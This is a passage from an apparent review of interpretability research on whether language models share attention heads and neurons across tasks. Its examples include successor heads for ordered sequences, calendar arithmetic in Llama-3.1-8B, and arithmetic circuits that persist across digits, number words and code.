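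As a control, the researchers pasted in head outputs from a related task, such as "The currency used in Japan is" when the target was the capital. The related task uses some of the same heads, but its outputs did not raise accuracy on the target task as much. The gain therefore depends on what the heads write, not just on how active they are.

Lexical task heads also predict some of the model's mistakes. On prompts that the model got wrong, fewer of these heads were active and their outputs were weaker. For 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number or strength of these heads as the researchers added examples to the prompt. Replacing the heads' outputs with stronger ones from successful prompts corrected some of the failures.

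Another test used ambiguous prompts. In "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the second example could give either the missile's maker or its country, and the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Such prompts weakened the heads for the maker task and strengthened those for the country task. This is the kind of evidence the changed-input test calls for, since the state of the shared heads changes with the model's answer when the prompt changes.

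### "Cities" in one task and "companies" in another

Head 25 of layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or L16H25, writes words for cities when the question is about a capital, and words for companies when it is about a product's maker. Yang and colleagues cite it as a case where two tasks share a head that produces different outputs. Their lists of decoded words show the same pattern in more tasks, and in a second head, L17H4:

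| Task | Words from L16H25 | Words from L17H4 |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | cities, towns | cities, towns |
| Product to maker | companies, firms | companies, organization |
| Park to country | countries, nations | countries |
| Musician to instrument | "instruments", among unrelated fragments | instruments |

L16H25 may have a single function, writing the category of the expected answer, with the category as its argument, much as a mover head takes the word it copies as its argument. Alternatively, the head may have learned several separate associations, such as one that links questions about capitals to "cities" and another that links questions about products to "companies". In that case, the two tasks use the same head without sharing a procedure.

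The decoded words fit the first explanation better. In all four tasks, they name the answer's category. If the head had unrelated functions, its outputs would probably be less uniform, like those of the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that responds to line width, years and the pieces of long words. L16H25 also writes "cities" for "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", where neither "city" nor "capital" appears. Earlier layers must therefore have computed the kind of answer that comes next from London and Seoul, and the head may only pass on the result.

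But the evidence comes from a few prompts per task, and the selection method biases it. Yang and colleagues list a head for a task only when its output matches that task's words, so the tables leave out prompts on which it writes something else. A head that named categories in these tasks but did something unrelated in ordinary text would look the same in the tables as one that names categories in all text. The general function is also hard to state precisely. Head L13H22 writes "opposite" for antonyms and "multiple" for plurals, which describe how the answer relates to the question, not the answer's category. Widening the description to "writes words about the task" would include these, but that is nearly the criterion by which the researchers chose the heads, so it predicts little.

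The control with the related task does not settle the matter either, because under both explanations the heads' outputs for a currency question would not help with a capital. It would be more informative to check whether the patched prompt "Japan:" now produces "yen". Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on computer code. They found one group of heads that writes "Python" when the model is writing Python and another that writes "JavaScript" when it is writing JavaScript. One head, L9H13, is in both groups. When they moderately strengthened the Python heads on JavaScript problems, the model wrote Python 90% of the time. However, they changed whole groups of heads, so the test does not show what L9H13 contributes.

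A better test of L16H25 would use a new category, such as examples that pair countries with their national birds, because the model is less likely to have learned a special association for that task. If the head has one general function, it should write "birds". If it wrote nothing recognizable while the model still answered correctly, separate associations would be more likely. A single function with different arguments is the better explanation for L16H25, but no experiment has tested it directly.

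### A shared core under relation-specific heads

Copying from context can also cause errors. In "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the first sentence is true but irrelevant, yet it makes "Tokyo" more likely as the next word. Researchers call this contextual entrainment. An induction head would produce this effect, because it would match the second "is" to the first and copy the word that followed, "Tokyo". Earlier work found heads whose removal reduces entrainment and concluded that these heads are largely specific to each relation, such as the one between countries and capitals.

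Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, put this to the test in Llama-3.1-8B with 19 relations in four families. One family covers attributes such as color and shape, for example, and another covers parts and wholes. For each relation, they searched for the 80 heads whose removal most increases the margin, the logit of the right answer minus that of the distracting one. The distracting sentence had lowered this margin by 3.86 logits on average. They then removed each set of heads on prompts about every other relation:

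| Heads found on | Average rise in the margin, in logits |
|---|---|
| The same relation | 4.72 |
| Another relation in the same family | 3.16 |
| A relation in a different family | 2.80 |

Heads found on an unrelated relation still had about 60% of the effect of heads found on the relation itself, whereas removing 80 random heads lowered the margin by 0.3. The advantage for relations in the same family was small and barely statistically reliable.

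Zheng and Shi also searched for 80 heads on a mixture of all the relations. This "global" set shared about 33 heads on average with each relation's own set, compared with 6.25 expected by chance. They also report that 75 of its 80 heads appeared in at least one relation's set, though about 63 would have if the 19 sets had been random draws of 80 from the model's 1,024 heads.

How often heads recurred is better evidence of a shared core. The 80 heads found most often in the separate searches recovered nearly as much of the margin as the global set, with an average score of 1.35 compared with 1.46, where 1 means the margin returned to the level it had without the distraction. Rarely found heads scored 0.08. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, from other developers, showed the same overall pattern.

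A score above 1 means that removing the heads raised the margin by more than the distraction had lowered it. This may be because removal also seems to raise the margin by about one logit on prompts without a distracting sentence. Subtracting that from the total rise of 4.9 logits leaves 3.9, almost exactly the size of the original drop. Zheng and Shi also tried a gentler intervention, replacing the heads' outputs at the final position with those from the prompt without the distracting sentence. This recovered 60% of the lost margin for the global set and 6.5% for rarely found heads.

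It is less clear that the core performs one general procedure. All 19 relations use prompts with two sentences that have the same wording but different subjects. The common heads may only implement a rule about repeated wording, and may be shared because the prompts are so similar. Zheng and Shi tested whether heads found with one wording still work with another. The recovery score fell only from 1.67 to 1.49 for associations such as capitals, but from 1.72 to 0.97 for taxonomic relations such as "a sparrow is a kind of bird". However, the two sentences in each prompt still match each other in both wordings. Prompts in which the distracting sentence is worded differently from the question would separate the two explanations.

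Removing heads found on a single relation also had more side effects. On ordinary factual questions without a distraction, the right answer was among the model's top three predictions 82.9% of the time before any removal, 84.1% after the global set was removed, and 72.3% after the heads found on capitals were removed instead. Removing the heads found on capitals also lowered the figure from 85.6% to 41.7% on questions about which constellation a star belongs to. Searches on one relation apparently pick up heads that the model needs to recall facts. Removing the global set did some harm too. Zheng and Shi tested how well the model used examples in the prompt to correct spelling, translate and apply artificial mappings. Across these tasks, the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions 66.9% of the time before the removal and 61.0% after it. The loss came from the artificial mappings,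 since spelling correction and translation stayed at 100%. Some of the heads that copy the wrong word therefore probably also help the model use its context.

### Counting symbols and weighing reports

In all the tasks so far, the model must produce a word, and the shared heads help to find or copy it. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* tests whether the heads that respond to counts of meaningless symbols also matter when a model uses written evidence. The symbolic prompts contain 200 letters, each B or C, in varying proportions. The researchers measure how much the proportion shifts the model's preference between two answers, such as "yes" and "no", neither of which is correct. In Pythia-410M, they select eight heads that carry this effect.

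They then gave the model sixteen short reports, some saying an item is open and others saying it is closed, and asked whether more reports supported one state than the other. The reports use phrases like "not closed", so counting the words "open" and "closed" does not give the answer. The model was right 77.2% of the time. Removing the eight heads found on symbols lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 15.2 for eight heads selected on written reports and 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. In a larger follow-up on GPT-2 and two Pythia models, the drop ranged from 4.9 to 8.6 points.

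Both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the heads may weigh evidence in both or merely help produce these two words. The researchers say that their results cannot distinguish these possibilities. Some of their other findings suggest that the heads at least partly help produce the answer. When they changed the answer words on the symbolic prompts, the best heads changed too. Removing heads selected for the answers "various" and "successful" eliminated 77% of the effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Heads that only compared the number of Bs and Cs should work equally well with any answers. The heads also act almost entirely at the final position. Removing their outputs at the positions of the symbols, where one might expect counting to happen, eliminated at most 6% of the effect.

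## Numbers, months and other ordered sequences

Continuing an ordered sequence gives an exact test of whether two tasks share a procedure, because numbers and months both require finding the last item and producing the next one. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) looked for the circuits that do this in GPT-2 Small for numerals, number words and months.

### Three circuits with a common core

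A typical prompt gives February, March and April as the birth months of three people and ends with "Madison was born in". The prompts for numerals and number words replace only the months. The items range from 1 to 12, or from January to December. In the corrupted prompts, random items of the same kind replace the sequence, so "1 2 3" might become "8 1 4".

The search starts from the whole model. It replaces one component at a time with its average output over the corrupted prompts, and drops the component if the rest of the model keeps at least 80% of the full model's logit difference, which is the score of the next item minus that of the last one. It passes through the layers repeatedly until it can drop no more components.

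Lan and colleagues list the heads in each circuit but give no overlap scores. The counts below come from their lists, with their version of the IOI circuit as an unrelated baseline:

| Pair of circuits | Heads in each | Shared | Expected by chance | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals and number words | 14 and 19 | 13 | 1.8 | 0.65 |
| Numerals and months | 14 and 13 | 8 | 1.3 | 0.42 |
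| Number words and months | 19 and 13 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.45 |
| Numerals and IOI | 14 and 26 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| Number words and IOI | 19 and 26 | 4 | 3.4 | 0.10 |
| Months and IOI | 13 and 26 | 2 | 2.3 | 0.05 |

Eight heads appear in all three sequence circuits, while their overlap with the IOI circuit is about what chance would produce. The overlap among the sequence circuits is therefore clearly above the baseline, at least when the baseline is a task with very different prompts.

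Lan and colleagues also measured each circuit's faithfulness on all three sequence tasks:

| Circuit | On numerals | On number words | On months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| IOI | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The IOI circuit in this test included all 12 MLP blocks, so the blocks alone cannot continue a sequence. The number circuits handle months very well, but the months circuit does badly on numbers, so numbers must depend on additional heads. Lan and colleagues suggest that months may be easier because few other words can plausibly follow, whereas numbers listed in ordinary text may be counts that jump, for example, from 4 to 55.

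### Finding the sequence and taking the next step

Four of the shared heads matter most. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of the logit difference lost when the head is missing from the isolated circuit, and the second is the loss when it is missing from the full model:

| Head | Proposed role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Detects repeated words | 44 / 5 | 79 / 92 | 52 / 30 |
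| 4.4 | Links neighboring items that are in order | 33 / 13 | 34 / 52 | 73 / 54 |
| 7.11 | Carries the sequence to the final position | 42 / 47 | 45 / 62 | 45 / 47 |
| 9.1 | Attends to the last item and promotes the next | 35 / 9 | 28 / 30 | 43 / 44 |

The same heads matter to very different degrees across tasks. Removing head 9.1 from the full model lowers performance by 44% on months but only 9% on numerals, perhaps because other heads compensate on numerals.

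The MLP block in layer 9 seems to contribute more than head 9.1. Ablating it reduced the logit difference by 71% on numerals and 84% on the other two tasks. Lan and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the residual stream after each layer. In 91% to almost 100% of prompts, depending on the task, the top token after layer 8 was a member of the sequence, and it changed to the next member at layer 9. Ablating the first MLP block had a similar effect (63% to 96%), but that block is probably general-purpose, since IOI needs it too. GPT-2 Small can do IOI without the layer-9 block, so that block is not general-purpose.

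### Successor heads

Head 9.1 is a successor head, which turns an item into the next one in its order. Researchers can find such heads from a model's weights, without running a sequence prompt. Lan and colleagues took a token's vector after the first MLP block, multiplied it by the matrix that determines what a head writes, and converted the result to token scores. They then checked whether the next item was among the five highest-scoring tokens. Head 9.1 passed this test for 87% of the numerals from 1 to 97 and 91% of number words, compared with about 3% for the average head.

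Another group independently described successor heads at about the same time, in models whose parameter counts span almost three orders of magnitude. It found that the vectors of ordered tokens share a subspace that encodes each token's place in its sequence, such as second for both "February" and "2". The group identified ten features there, one for each remainder after division by ten. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32", "172", "twelve", "second" and "February". A single rule that moves each feature to the next could therefore work for numbers, ordinals and months.

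If the rule acts only on an item's place in the order, something else must determine whether the answer is a number or a month. The same group found that vectors for place and type can be added, so a "month" vector plus a vector for 2 decodes as "February". Head 9.1 is consistent with this separation, because it writes ordinals instead of month names. For "August", its top tokens include "eighth" and "ninth". By Lan and colleagues' measure, it gives the next ordinal for 31% of months, and no other head in GPT-2 Small does this. The layer-9 MLP block, which runs directly after the head, could turn "ninth" into "September", but no patching experiment has tested that step.

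Llama-2-7B contains a similar pair of heads. Head 5.25 links items that are in order, and head 20.17 has a successor score of 33%, compared with an average of 0.5%. Removing head 20.17 from each task's circuit lowered performance by 57% on numerals, 40% on number words and 27% on months.

### Order or list format

All three tasks place items at regular intervals in near-identical sentences, so some of the shared heads may only track that pattern. The search partly guards against this because the corrupted prompts have the same format, so a head that tracks only the format should drop out. Head 0.1 still stayed in all three circuits, although Lan and colleagues think it detects any repetition. They also say that head 7.11 may recognize where in the pattern an item is due. Either head could be applying one narrow rule that similar prompts trigger.

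A prompt that mixed ordered months with scrambled numerals separates order from format more directly. Head 1.5, which is in the two number circuits, linked items of the same kind in both sequences. Head 4.4 linked the months but not the scrambled numerals, so it responds to order and not just to the presence of a list. This test changed the input but measured only where the head attends.

Lan and colleagues also examined, in less detail, decreasing sequences, letters of the alphabet and the greater-than task. They found a few shared components but more differences, and give no counts. A decreasing list has the same format and items as an increasing one, so the list format does not seem to explain the core of eight heads. The alphabet result also counts against explaining the core as a fully general "next item" procedure, since that should work for letters, which are ordered as strictly as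 months.

Two more prompts would help show whether the heads find the next item or respond to the list format. A question such as which month follows April requires the next item but contains no list. Replacing the sequence with unordered things, such as colors, in the same sentences keeps the format but removes the order. Heads that matter for the first prompt but not the second would be good candidates for a shared procedure.

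Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 Small must predict an end year later than the start year. This takes more than finding the next item in a sequence, because a war that began in 1732 has 67 valid endings within the century, from 33 to 99. Attention heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the final MLP blocks then raise the probability of later years. Hanna and colleagues found that related tasks activate the same circuit, and concluded that the mechanism is complex but active in diverse contexts.

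### Calendar questions as ordinary sums

In Llama-2-7B, the heads for continuing sequences also affect arithmetic. Ablating the circuit for any one sequence task, usually 80 to 90 of the 1,024 heads, made the model fail on 92% to 100% of prompts in tests of sequences with larger steps and of two-digit addition and subtraction. Removing 100 random heads caused failure on 3% to 33%. However, removing that many influential heads could disrupt many other abilities, and the study has no unrelated task as a control. Removing only three heads (5.25, 16.0 and 20.17) is more informative. It made the model fail on 37% of 43 questions such as what month it is nine months after August, compared with 13% for random sets of three. For that question, the answer changed from May to November. Lan and colleagues speculated that the model might convert the month to a number, add, and convert back.

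In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) compared how Llama-3.1-8B handles plain sums such as "6+8=" and questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour time. For each task, they trained a method to find a small subspace of the residual stream, 8 to 16 of its 4,096 dimensions, that carries one variable. For example, replacing the month in "two months after April" with the month from "six months after October" should change the answer to December. On the calendar and clock tasks, just before the MLP block of layer 18, they could separately swap the month, day or hour and the number to be added, with 93% to 99% success. After that block, they could swap the answer instead, so the block appears to combine the two numbers.

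They then patched between tasks, which the training had not included:

1. Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce February, the month two places past December. This worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly. On all three calendar and clock tasks, the predicted answer appeared at least 40% of the time.
2. Patching from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum should produce 14. The predicted sum appeared in more than 60% of cases, if one counts answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114. The output was never a month.

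Surface similarity between the prompts does not easily explain the second result, since a sum and a question about August look very different. The result is also evidence against a computation that moves around a circle of 12 months, because questions whose totals are 3 and 15 both have the answer March but produced different numbers after patching.

### The neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP block, about 0.2% of the block. They chose neurons that write mainly into the subspace for the sum, with a cut-off set by eye. The same cut-off gave 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays, all of them among the 28, and 26 for hours, of which 25 were. They then set either these 28 neurons or all the others in the block to zero:

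| Task | Intact accuracy | Only the 28 left in the block | The 28 set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months, adding up to 12 | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays, adding up to 7 | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours, adding up to 24 | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Sums of numbers up to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

Each neuron responds periodically as the total rises, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The period-2 neurons distinguish odd totals from even ones. A total of 14 is four tenths of the way around a circle of period 10 and four fifths of the way around one of period 5, and several such positions together identify the number. None has the period of 12 or 7 that one would expect if the model counted in months or weekdays. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed only two period-2 neurons, probability moved from the right month to its neighbors.

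The shared procedure computes the sum by combining neurons that each follow a simple periodic rule. Removing the 28 neurons also reduced accuracy on reworded questions, from 41% to 22% on one about a deadline a few days away and from 39% to 23% on one about a flight time. The experiments did not include tasks unrelated to numbers, so they do not show how much else depends on these neurons.

The evidence for weekdays is less clear. Patching matched the predictions only when Feucht and colleagues assumed that Monday is 5. In another experiment, which steered the activations toward a chosen total, the best results came from counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. The researchers could not explain the discrepancy. The steering also had to be ten times the natural strength of the signal, and it failed on some individual questions.

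### After December

If a model finds the next month by adding one to the current month's number, it should have trouble after December, because 13 is not a month. It would need a separate step to turn 13 into January. A model that had memorized the order of the months would do as well after December as after April. If the "add one" rule acted only on last digits, the model would treat December (12) like February (2) and predict March. The prompts for GPT-2 Small could not test these predictions, because their sequences stay between 1 and 12.

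Llama-3.1-8B shows the predicted weakness on calendar questions:

| Task | Accuracy when the total stays within the cycle | Accuracy when it goes past the end |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 100% | 61% |

Part of the drop in accuracy comes from larger numbers, since some questions add as many as 24 months. But the reported figures imply that even when the model adds at most 12 months, it gets only about two thirds of the questions that pass December right. If the model moved around a circle, "two months after November" would be no harder than "two months after June".

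Patching shows that in many of its errors the model adds correctly but fails to convert the total back to a month. Feucht and colleagues took month questions that the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", and patched them into a sum. The correct total (here 30) appeared in 63% of cases. The conversion does not seem to be a general operation for remainders, because the model is worse at explicit questions of the form "(a + b) mod 12" than at the equivalent calendar questions. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the conversion works. In Llama-3.1-8B, then, months, hours and plain sums share the addition, but the conversion back to a month or hour may be specific to each task.

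## Arithmetic written in digits, words and code

Llama-3.1-8B uses the same few neurons to add months, hours and plain numbers. The same sum can also be written in several ways, such as "44 + 22 =", "forty-four plus twenty-two equals", a line of Python or a story about apples. If the model has a general procedure for adding, the notation should matter only while it reads the numbers and writes the answer. If it relies on narrow rules learned from strings of digits, those rules may not apply to sums written without digits.

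### Many narrow rules for one answer

Much of the evidence that models calculate with narrow rules comes from Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied Llama-3-8B in most detail and checked their results on Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts have the form "226 - 68 =", and they kept only those the model answered correctly. In Llama-3-8B, the calculation runs roughly as follows:

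1. At each number, neurons in the first MLP block respond to simple properties of that number. One is active for numbers above 100, another for numbers that end in 8.
2. Three attention heads copy information about the first number, the operator and the second number to the final position, the equals sign.
3. From layer 16 on, neurons at the final position respond to patterns in the two numbers or in their result. Many of them directly raise the scores of answers that fit the pattern.

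These later neurons follow simple rules. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to a remainder, to a digit in a certain place, or to two equal numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

A few such rules are enough to single out one number. Suppose three apply to 226 − 68: the result lies between 150 and 180, ends in 8, and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. If each rule adds one logit to every number that fits it, the right answer, 158, gains three logits. The numbers 168 and 178 gain two each, and no other number gains more.

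In Llama-3-8B, 200 neurons (about 1.5%) in each of the last 16 layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on an operator. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these 3,200 neurons to at least one type of rule, counting a match when the rule covered more than 60% of the prompts that activated the neuron most. Some of the matches may be loose, because their list of possible rules is long and includes many overlapping ranges and remainders.

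Ablation provides firmer evidence. Setting all the neurons for one rule to zero reduced accuracy on prompts that the rule should cover by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and reduced it less on other prompts. Removing one rule does limited damage because several others favor the same answer. Removing neurons from all the rules that apply to a given prompt reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules do not apply.

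Llama-3-8B gets 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons had heuristics that applied to the wrongly answered prompts, but these neurons raised the score of the right answer slightly less.

The four operators use partly different neurons. The average Jaccard index between two operators' lists is 0.54, compared with less than 0.01 for random lists. At that index, two lists of 3,200 neurons share about 70% of their neurons. Addition and division therefore already share many narrow rules when both use digits.

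These findings may not hold for every model, because in the four models a number such as 226 is one token. Rai and colleagues ran their addition experiments only on Llama because GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens. Nikankin and colleagues say that analyzing models that split numbers into single digits might lead to different conclusions.

### Adding in text that is not a sum

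A rule that a model learned from sums could still apply elsewhere. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such cases in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. They trained a network of 30 million features to imitate the model's MLP neurons, since a feature often has a clearer meaning than a neuron. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature influences later features and the output. The graph describes the imitation, so they tested the graph's predictions by changing activations in the real model.

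For the sum 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths:

- A rough path uses the approximate size of the two numbers. One of its features is active when a number near 36 and a number near 60 are added, and it leads to a feature for sums near 92.
- A precise path uses only the last digits. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The 6-plus-9 feature works like one entry in a memorized addition table, so it is as narrow as the rules in Llama-3-8B. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it found the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which does not match the graph.

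The 6-plus-9 feature is narrow, but it is active in very different kinds of text. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. In a table of business costs, it was active where an amount of about $26,900 should grow by about $9,000. It was also active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume 36 appeared in 1995. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives the year of publication, so the year's last digit follows from 6 plus 9.

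In the citation prompt, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6-plus-9 feature with one for 9 plus 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the addition table implies. This passes the transfer test with a new answer, which would not happen if the feature merely favored "1995". Surface similarity is also a poor explanation, because the prompts look nothing alike.

The same kind of feature can contribute to an intermediate step. The model correctly evaluates "(4 + 5) * 3" as 27. The features for 4 plus 5 push toward the answer 9, and when other features signal that a multiplication follows, the 4-plus-5 features also feed the steps that lead to 27.

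It is unclear how common this reuse is. Lindsey and colleagues chose cases that their method explained well, and they say it gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try. They report that when the 6-plus-9 feature is active, there is often a reason to expect a number ending in 5, but they give no rate, and they tested the swap on one citation. A feature in the imitation network can also combine the work of many neurons, so two contexts can share a feature without relying on the same few neurons.

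### Four ways to write 44 + 22

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of notations in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same 2,000 problems in four formats: digits, and number words in English, Spanish and Italian. Each problem involved adding or subtracting two or three numbers, each with two or three digits. Each prompt included one solved example in the same format.

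To find a circuit for each format, they paired every problem with a version that swaps plus and minus, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They recorded the model's own answers to both and used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron at the last position contributes to the model's preference for one answer over the other. The 1% of neurons with the highest average scores form the circuit. Because the method uses the model's own answers, it works even where the model is usually wrong. A neuron that only represents one of the numbers has the same activation in both versions and scores zero, so the circuits contain neurons that depend on the operation or the result.

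| Format | Median accuracy | Jaccard index with the digit circuit | Approximate share of neurons in common | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% | 0.47 |

Two random sets of 1% of the neurons would have a Jaccard index of about 0.005, so even the Italian circuit overlaps with the digit circuit about 14 times as much as expected by chance. Still, most neurons in each verbal circuit are outside the digit circuit. The ranking by overlap matches the ranking by accuracy, and it held in every model.

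Models whose circuit for arithmetic in English words overlaps more with their digit circuit also solve those problems more accurately. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 13 models, several of them from the same family. The correlation for Italian was not statistically significant. It is unclear whether overlap causes the higher accuracy, since more training on number words might both help a model solve verbal problems and lead it to represent them more like digits.

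### Which problems the model gets right

Scores for single problems are more informative because they allow comparisons within the same model. For each verbal problem, de Varda and colleagues summed the attribution scores of the neurons in the digit circuit to measure how much the model's choice depended on them. The sum was higher for problems the model solved correctly. This correlation was reliable in 12 of 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and nine in Italian, with medians of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29.

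The model almost always failed on problems where it barely used the digit circuit. It was more likely to succeed when it used the circuit heavily, but it could still fail. This would be expected if the model needed the digit circuit to get the answer but could also go wrong at another step, such as reading the number words.

The asymmetry arises partly because the models rarely succeed. The median model's accuracy in Italian is 6.8%, so always predicting that it will fail would be right about 93% of the time. The result is more informative in English, where the median model solves over a third of the problems.

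Attribution scores are estimates, so the team also patched the neurons directly. They gave the model a problem with its signs reversed, replaced the digit circuit's activations at the last position with those from the original problem, and measured how far the model's preference returned to the original answer. The effect was larger on problems the model solved, with a positive correlation in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format. The correlation was much larger than for random neurons matched by layer.

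They then compared the circuit measure with simpler ways to predict success in Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest was the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one token. Entropy explained about as much of the variation in correctness as the circuit measure in English (11.9% against 11.0%), but far more in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%). It therefore works at least as well for identifying answers to distrust, and it needs no circuit. However, the circuit measure added some information in all three languages, and it matched or beat two classifiers trained on 2,000 problems written in digits to predict whether the model would answer correctly.

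For Llama-3.1-8B, the team built samples in which the model solved exactly 80% of the problems in each format, and found a circuit from each. The circuit from any format, not only digits, predicted success in every other format, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. A digit circuit found from unsolved problems had little predictive value, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.11. That circuit is noisier because it came from only 400 problems, compared with 1,600 for the circuit from solved problems. Still, the comparison suggests that solved problems share something across formats that unsolved ones lack.

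### Symbols, word problems and Python

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found much more sharing. They applied the method of Nikankin and colleagues to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, writing each calculation as symbols, as Python code and as a word problem. For each operator and format, they collected 200 prompts that the model solved, ranked the late-layer neurons at the last position, and kept those that were near the top in all three formats.

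In Llama-3-8B, the shared set for addition contains 784 neurons, whereas random lists would share almost none. The overlap was highest when each list contained the 50 to 100 most important neurons per layer, and it shrank as the lists got longer. The formats therefore share the most important neurons, while the less important ones tend to be specific to one format.

Naganna and colleagues then tested whether the shared neurons are sufficient and necessary in the late layers. To test sufficiency, they replaced all late-layer MLP neurons except the shared ones with their average activations. For addition and subtraction, the model recovered nearly all of its performance when the shared neurons came from lists of about 100 to 500 per layer. Multiplication and division recovered more gradually. To test necessity, they replaced only the shared neurons, and performance fell sharply. Replacing the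 same number of random neurons had little effect.

Both tests left attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the model could still read the problem, choose the operation and bring the numbers to the last position differently in each format. Faithfulness here compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit, so a score near 100% does not mean that the model answers every problem correctly.

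The neurons also seem to follow the same rules in each format. Naganna and colleagues sorted them into families, such as "result in a certain range" or "operand with a certain remainder", separately for symbols, code and word problems. For addition in the 8B model, 54% of the neurons were assigned exactly the same families in all three formats, compared with about 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels. The rate for the other operators was 20% to 25%, still far above the shuffled rate. Agreement was higher when partial matches counted, with an average Jaccard index of 0.75 between the families assigned in two formats.

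### Whether the repair carries the answer

Naganna and colleagues also tried to explain why a model can solve a problem in one format and fail in another. They collected up to 600 such problems for each pair of formats and copied the shared neurons' activations at the last position of the successful run into the failed run.

With neurons from lists of about 50 per layer, this repaired more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions written in symbols, whether the successful run came from code or a word problem. It repaired 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. For division, it repaired about 90% with word problems as the source, but results varied with code. Using random neurons instead repaired almost no failures. Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from using a different circuit.

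The repairs are weaker evidence for this than their success rate suggests, because the source and the failed problem have the same numbers and therefore the same answer. Two other results make it likely that the pasted activations contain that answer:

- A classifier trained on the residual stream at the last position could identify the right answer more than half the time from layer 19 on in Llama-3-8B, in all three formats. The researchers pasted activations from layer 16 on.
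- Between 75% and 81% of the rule labels for addition in that model concern the result, such as its last digits or its range. Only a minority concern the two numbers being added.

Copying activations from a successful run into neurons that signal "ends in 8" and "between 150 and 180" will raise the score of 158, whatever the failed run computed. The copied signal could outweigh the wrong answer even if the failed run had used entirely different neurons.

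The random control shows that disturbing the late layers does not by itself correct errors, but it cannot show whether the shared neurons carry the answer or restore a step in the calculation. Most late-layer neurons have little effect on any sum, so random ones would repair almost nothing in either case.

Naganna and colleagues also describe a mismatched control, which takes the activations from a problem with other numbers, but they do not report its outcome in their discussion of the results. Recording which number the model then produces would help show whether the neurons encode the answer or restore some general state needed for adding. For example, if the failed problem is 44 + 22 and the activations come from 31 + 50, the model should output 81 in the first case and 66 in the second. Since most of the shared neurons respond to the result, 81 seems more likely.

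Researchers could also paste only layers 16 to 18, before the classifier can reliably identify the answer. If later layers completed the sum, the shared neurons would carry more than the finished answer. Researchers could also use a source with different numbers but the same answer, such as 40 + 26. If that repaired 44 + 22 equally well, the information about the original numbers would not matter.

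The repairs do show that the last layers use these neurons' activity in the same way whether a problem is written in symbols, code or words. This is a form of reuse, since all the formats share a way to represent a result and turn it into a number. The repairs don't establish whether the earlier steps are also shared. The tests of sufficiency and necessity are better evidence on this point because they don't use an answer from another run.

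### Why the two studies seem to disagree

One of these studies finds that digits and Italian number words share an eighth of their neurons, and the other that a shared set of neurons does nearly all the late-layer work. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | de Varda and colleagues | Naganna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13 from six families | Three Llama-3 models |
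| Formats | Digits and three languages of number words | Symbols, word problems and Python |
| Problems used to find the circuit | Solved and unsolved | Solved only |
| Layers | All | 16 and later in the 8B model |
| Position | Last | Last |
| Neurons kept | Top 1% of the whole model | Top neurons in each layer |

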